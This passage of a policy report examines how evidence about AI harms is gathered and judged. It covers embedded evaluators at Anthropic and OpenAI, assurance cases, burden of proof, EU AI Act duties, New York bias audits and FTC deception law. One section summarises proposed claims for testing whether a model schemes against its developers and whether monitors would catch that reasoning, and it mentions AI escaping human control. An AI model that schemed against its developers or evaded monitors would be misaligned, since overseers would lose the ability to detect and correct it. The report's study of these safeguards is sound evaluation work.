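Incident reports give false assurance when people stop sending them. Cha points out that the people who report problems may not be the ones who benefit, and that people's idea of what harms them can change as they use a personalised system. The city should therefore look for errors without waiting for complaints. Each month it could telephone 200 randomly chosen residents whom the chatbot turned away. If the calls turn up more errors over time while complaints stay flat, complaints are a poor guide to how often the chatbot is wrong.

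### Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies decide who sees much of this evidence. In autumn 2026, two of them announced that outside assessors would work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, while Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

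The terms differ even among assessors at the same company. The table draws on the announcements by the assessors at OpenAI, which are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also draws on two reports, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

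| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | Its own report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
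| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls within these | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information, but a board committee gets the full report |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built as examples of Anthropic's categories. All three assessors may tell readers about the effect of redactions. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI declined. This is useful because it shows where an assessor wanted to look but couldn't.

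OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter a whistleblower. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Security is also a fair reason for some limits. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

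METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can add. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Readers of the public report could hardly have known that the figure was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

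But readers still can't check METR's reasoning in full, so they have to rely on its judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for a companion assessment.

This makes the assessors' independence important. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence but doesn't address the argument about authority. Funding may become a bigger problem as the work grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*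 (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding such work, and that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and lists, for each, the supporting evidence and what would defeat the claim. Engineers have long written such cases for railways and nuclear plants.

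Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with assessors trying to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about whether a model works against its developers: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests don't provoke it, it never happened during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning, the behaviour may have happened without anyone noticing.

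Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI companies are ready for this. They don't usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. Claims about housing benefit advice are easier to verify, because the benefit's rules determine the right answers. The city's main claim could be "It is reasonable to let this version of the chatbot advise residents for the next year", supported by seven narrower claims.

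| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right at least as often as the telephone line's | A randomized trial with invented households | The trial left out a common kind of tenancy |
| Accuracy differs by at most two points between fluent and broken English | 10,000 test messages per group, and rewritten real enquiries | A larger gap in the real enquiries |
| The explanation names what decided the answer | A separate program applies the benefit rules and lists those it used, and auditors have read its code | An answer changes with a factor that the explanation omits |
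| Nobody can read a transcript after 90 days | An outside body destroys the keys, and auditors search for planted transcripts | A readable transcript, or a system missing from the list |
| Residents who dispute wrong advice get it corrected | Participants dispute planted errors | Officers uphold the errors |
| Dangerous advice occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions | Trained readers find none in 30,000 randomly chosen sessions | The charity reports cases that the readers had passed as safe |
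| These results apply to the version residents use | The city reruns the tests before every update | Someone changes the chatbot's instructions without a rerun |

The sample sizes follow from the earlier calculations. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time for both groups, 10,000 messages in each group give a margin of error of about 1.1 points, which is within the two-point limit. If 30,000 sessions contain no cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate.

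Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others only remove the support for it. A readable transcript on day 91 refutes the claim about deletion. If the trial left out a common kind of tenancy, the chatbot may still give good advice, but the city no longer has adequate evidence that it does.

A case that depends on several claims can be much less certain than any one of them. If the city is 95% sure of each of the seven claims, the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 65%, because the seven 5% chances of error can add up to 35%. To be 95% sure of all seven, the city would need to be about 99.3% sure of each.

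The list can also miss violations caused by how components interact, which Rismani and colleagues note can cause harm even when each component works as intended. For example, officers might read the chatbot's summary to save time before answering a dispute, and then repeat its mistake. Testing the fifth claim can reveal this, but only if participants dispute advice through the same route, and with the same summaries, as real residents. The city should therefore invite people who want the case to fail, such as tenants' advisers, to look for missing claims.

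### Who has to prove what

For some violations, nobody can get adequate evidence, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. For example, every vendor fails if it has to prove that no copy of a transcript exists anywhere, but almost every vendor, including the dishonest ones, passes if critics have to prove that a copy exists.

One position is that the maker should bear the burden of proof, because it controls the evidence, can produce it most cheaply and profits from the product. New medicines are approved in roughly this way. The opposing position is that people who want to stop a product should have to show that it does harm. Delay also harms people, such as families who would have claimed a benefit with the chatbot's help, and large companies can afford to produce proof that small ones can't.

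A compromise is to make the standard depend on the stakes. Let *q* be the probability that the system commits the violation, *B* the benefit of approving it if it doesn't, and *H* the net harm if it does. Approval does more good than harm on average if

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, *q* has to be below 50%, and if it would be nine times as large, below 10%. This is a sensible way to set a standard, but *q* still has to be estimated, and a vendor and its critics may start from very different guesses. Where evidence is missing because the organisation chose not to create it, the organisation should bear the burden of proof, because otherwise a city could protect itself by keeping no logs.

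If no evidence can be obtained, a regulator has four main options. One is to withhold approval, which makes sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible. But residents then lose the service, and some will turn to a general chatbot whose provider has made them no promises.

Restricting use is often better. The city's chatbot could estimate a user's entitlement without a name or address, and refuse messages that contain either. A secretly kept transcript would then do less damage, although an unusual household might still be recognisable.

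Liability lets a company release its product but makes it pay for any harm. This gives the company a reason to find problems that no regulator thought of. But liability works badly for violations that victims never discover. If victims discover one violation in 50, and the company pays only for the harm in those cases, it pays for 2% of the total. To make up the difference, damages in each discovered case would have to be 50 times the harm, and a small company would go bankrupt before it could pay them.

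The regulator can also replace the principle with a procedure that an auditor can check. If nobody can show that an AI companion respects its users' autonomy, for example, the regulator can require two people outside the sales team to approve every change to the companion's instructions.

### When procedures become paperwork

Critics object that organisations learn to complete procedures without achieving their purpose, and the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, is a good example. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the danger, and that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. The document may have made matters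 worse by suggesting that someone had checked. User studies used for "human-washing" give the same false reassurance.

Defenders of procedures can reply that an untestable principle doesn't protect anyone either, and that a procedure can at least be tested. With the company's agreement, an auditor could submit a change that tells the companion to discourage users from seeing their friends, then stop it before it goes live. If both reviewers approve the change, the procedure isn't working.

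This reply works only if someone runs such tests without warning and the company claims nothing beyond following the procedure. The reviewers could reject every planted change and still miss a gradual influence that appears in no instruction. But if they have approved 200 changes in a row without asking a question, an auditor has good reason to plant a test change.

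## What current laws accept as proof

Some laws require companies to follow procedures, which they can often do without anyone testing how their systems affect people. Other laws ban an effect on people, such as misleading them, and a user study can be part of the proof.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and requires companies to disclose others. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has since postponed many of these duties. It proposed the change in November 2025, and the amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect later that month (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

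| Duty | Applies from | What a user study could help prove | What else an authority needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to manipulate people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 | The system changed people's decisions | The system's instructions and evidence of harm |
| To tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | People don't realise it | The product itself |
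| To mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Nothing | A program that looks for the mark |
| To design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027* | Overseers miss errors | Design documents and training records |
| To train high-risk systems on relevant and representative data | 2 December 2027* | Some groups get worse service, which is only a clue | The training data |
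| To keep logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027* | Nothing | The logs and documents |
| To monitor high-risk systems after release | 2 December 2027* | Users have problems that the company's monitoring missed | The monitoring plan and incident reports |

\* 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so following it is little evidence that the people overseeing a system catch its errors.

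### The ban on harmful manipulation

To show that a company broke the ban on manipulation, an authority has to establish four things:

1. The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People made a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
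4. The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

A randomized trial is the best evidence for the third point. In Google DeepMind's finance studies, the share of people who staked money was ten percentage points higher with the manipulative chatbot than in the control group. Unless this difference was due to chance, at least ten in every hundred people who used that chatbot made a bet they would not otherwise have made, though the trial doesn't show which people they were.

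The first point depends mainly on the conversations and the system's instructions. The second is the hardest to prove, because good evidence also changes people's decisions. A comparison with an honest chatbot would help. For the fourth, the authority needs to know what happens to real customers, since the funds in the trial were invented. It doesn't have to prove that the company wanted customers to lose their savings, or wait until they do.

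The ban therefore covers process harm only when it leads, or is likely to lead, to significant outcome harm. A chatbot that uses guilt to sell someone a cheap subscription probably doesn't break this rule, even though it manipulates the buyer.

Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A survey of users would be irrelevant, because the wrong does not depend on whether the person in the image finds out.

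### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Chatbot providers must make sure that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. AKOS confirms that the 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty. The duty does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

When a company leaves out the AI notice because "everyone can tell", a disclosure study can test whether people can. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, people labelled only 32% of their AI teammates as AI, so companies should be slow to assume that users will recognise an AI.

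But no percentage settles the legal question. If 70% of customers recognise the AI, an authority still has to decide whether the other 30% were careless. The exception's wording comes from EU consumer law, where judges decide for themselves how an average consumer would react. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about egg labels, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may commission a survey when they find this difficult.

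The duty also covers only systems that people interact with directly. It would not require a notice about software that chooses which posts people see, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to explain that software's main features in their terms and conditions.

### Oversight, data and records

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

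Most providers of high-risk systems, including those that sell hiring software, will assess their own compliance by checking their documentation and quality management. They have to test the system, but tests with people in real conditions are optional. If a provider runs one before release, participants generally have to consent, and the test can last up to six months, extendable once by up to six more. That is long enough to test whether recruiters catch the software's mistakes, but too short to detect many of the delayed harms discussed earlier.

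Proof of compliance with the duty on data comes almost entirely from records, because poor results for one group don't show what was in the training data. To compare results between groups, a company needs to know who belongs to each one. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make these comparisons easier.

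Providers must also collect data on how their systems perform after release and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. They can report only the incidents they find, so an authority could reasonably ask how they looked for them.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess their most capable models for four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition includes influence that people are unaware of or can't detect.

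Signatories to the code must evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art. The code's examples include benchmarks, simulations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A company may therefore be able to assess manipulation without any participants. But the code also requires evaluations to have internal and external validity, and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real ones.

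The European Parliament notes that following the code does not give a company the presumption of compliance that an official standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for these models.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a "bias audit", which is a test without participants. Employers who use certain software to assess job applicants, or employees for promotion, must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary of the audit. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

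Under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the software selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the city's own example, the software selected 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, which was the highest rate of any racial group. It selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is

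43.6% / 51.7% = 0.84

This is above the 0.8 that practitioners often use as a rule of thumb, but the law sets no passing score. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. Other laws still forbid them to discriminate.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

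The audit covers only one of the four kinds of unfairness described earlier, unequal outcomes, and it can miss some of those. When software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the impact ratio is 1. But if 15 men and 5 women have the top 20 scores, an employer who interviews only those 20 people will invite three times as many men as women.

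### What reviewers found in New York

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 published audits after hundreds of hours of searching. Of these, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit reports many ratios, some for tiny groups, so this doesn't show that half the tools were biased.

Missing information was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The city's example leaves out 250 such applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible results by assuming that all the applicants with missing information belonged to the same group. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the software selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

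Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%.

The law also lets auditors use test data if an employer has too few real decisions, and the city has set no requirements for this data. In some audits, the auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit provides no evidence about the software, although a job applicant who reads the summary might think it does. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

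Many employers published no audit under New York City's AI hiring law, and outsiders can't tell whether these employers are breaking the law or are exempt. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

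Enforcement was weak. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached the department. These calls were a kind of planted complaint and revealed a failure that would not have shown up in the department's own complaint statistics.

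The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more interviews and demonstrations of the software. It has also gained staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That should help it check audits, but the law still doesn't require anything more informative than an impact ratio.

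### Surveys of consumers as proof

American consumer law has long accepted something close to a user study as proof. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to mislead.

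Companies often imply things without stating them, and a survey can show what people understood. Suppose a company advertises an AI companion by promising "private chats you can delete any time", but keeps copies. Researchers randomly split a sample of likely customers in half. One half sees this advertisement, and the other sees it without the words "you can delete any time". Everyone then answers an open question about what happens to deleted chats.

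If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second say the company keeps no copies, the words misled about 25% of people, since 20% would have believed this anyway. This is a small randomized trial. Self-report is the right measure because the legal question is what people believe.

Competitors can also sue each other over misleading advertisements, and surveys are especially important in those cases. Courts have no fixed threshold for what share of people an advertisement must mislead. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck*, a 2002 case about a heartburn medicine, a federal appeals court accepted a survey in which about 15% of people were misled.

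If an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, such as children, the survey has to include that group, because the FTC judges the advertisement by how that group would understand it. Choice experiments like the one by Carroll and colleagues are more useful as legal evidence than as tests of a product, because they can help show that a privacy claim affects what people choose.

The FTC can also act without a survey. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that advertisements for cheese slices had exaggerated their calcium content. Kraft argued that the agency needed evidence from consumers, but the judges accepted the FTC's own reading of the advertisements.

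A survey can show how people understood a claim, but not whether the claim is false. To determine that, the FTC relies on tests and company records. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision of advertising its face-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

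In 2026, the FTC began to examine AI companies under the same law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October, and that they are part of an investigation, begun in the summer, into possible consumer protection violations. A source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop* said each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

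With these documents, the FTC could compare what the companies told the public about safety with what their staff knew. A survey could show how customers understood a word like "safe", but it could not replace the internal records, because customers cannot know about an incident that a company did not disclose. The FTC has not announced any findings, so the inquiry isn't evidence that either company misled anyone.

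Curi also reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. A survey of adults would be poor evidence of what children understood.

### The NIST framework

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. Under one item, evaluations with human subjects should meet applicable requirements, including those that protect participants, and should represent the relevant population.

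This is good advice, and it would rule out testing a tool for radiologists on undergraduates. But the item applies only to studies that an organisation has already decided to run, and it specifies no control group, minimum sample or measure that could detect the violation. The lender whose software turns down women could follow it by surveying a representative sample of satisfied applicants. Under other items, organisations are expected to evaluate fairness, privacy and environmental impact and document the results, but they can choose their own methods.

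### Documents where a test with people is possible

The AI Act's rules on human oversight are the clearest case of a law that accepts documents when better evidence is available. An employer that uses hiring software could rely on a checklist showing that its recruiters were trained and that the software has a stop button. Planting errors in the software's output would be a much better test of whether the recruiters catch its mistakes.

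Some tests with planted errors can be run during ordinary work, without a separate experiment that may be too expensive for a small company. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether staff notice them. Similarly, hiring software could occasionally recommend an invented applicant who lacks a required licence, then alert the recruiter before she invites him. This would be cheap once built, but it would not reveal bias that appears only across many choices that are each reasonable.

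New York's notices have a similar weakness. Employers must tell applicants at least ten business days in advance that they will use the software, but DCWP's guidance lets them do so with a general notice on their careers pages. An inspector can confirm that the notice is there, but to find out whether it informs anyone, researchers would have to let people apply for a job and then ask them how the employer would assess them.

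### Complaints about breaches that nobody notices

Other rules depend on people noticing violations that are hard or impossible to see. New York's department relied largely on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, and its guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the software. An applicant who never got a notice is unlikely to know either, or even that there was any software. As a result, more serious violations are less likely to produce a usable complaint.

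The EU's ban on manipulation could also be hard to enforce through complaints. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but most people in the writing experiments did not notice that their assistant was biased, and some manipulation works because people think the decision was their own. A lack of complaints would therefore be very weak evidence that companies are complying. Authorities will need to examine assistants' instructions and conversations, or commission trials, before any victim has been identified.

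Under American housing law, enforcement can start with a test rather than with a victim who noticed something. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black woman and a white man separately asked the same company about apartments, though neither meant to rent one. The company told him that apartments were available and told her that there were none. The Supreme Court held that she could sue because the law gave her a right to truthful information, whatever her reasons for asking. New York could give testers a similar role by letting them send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex.
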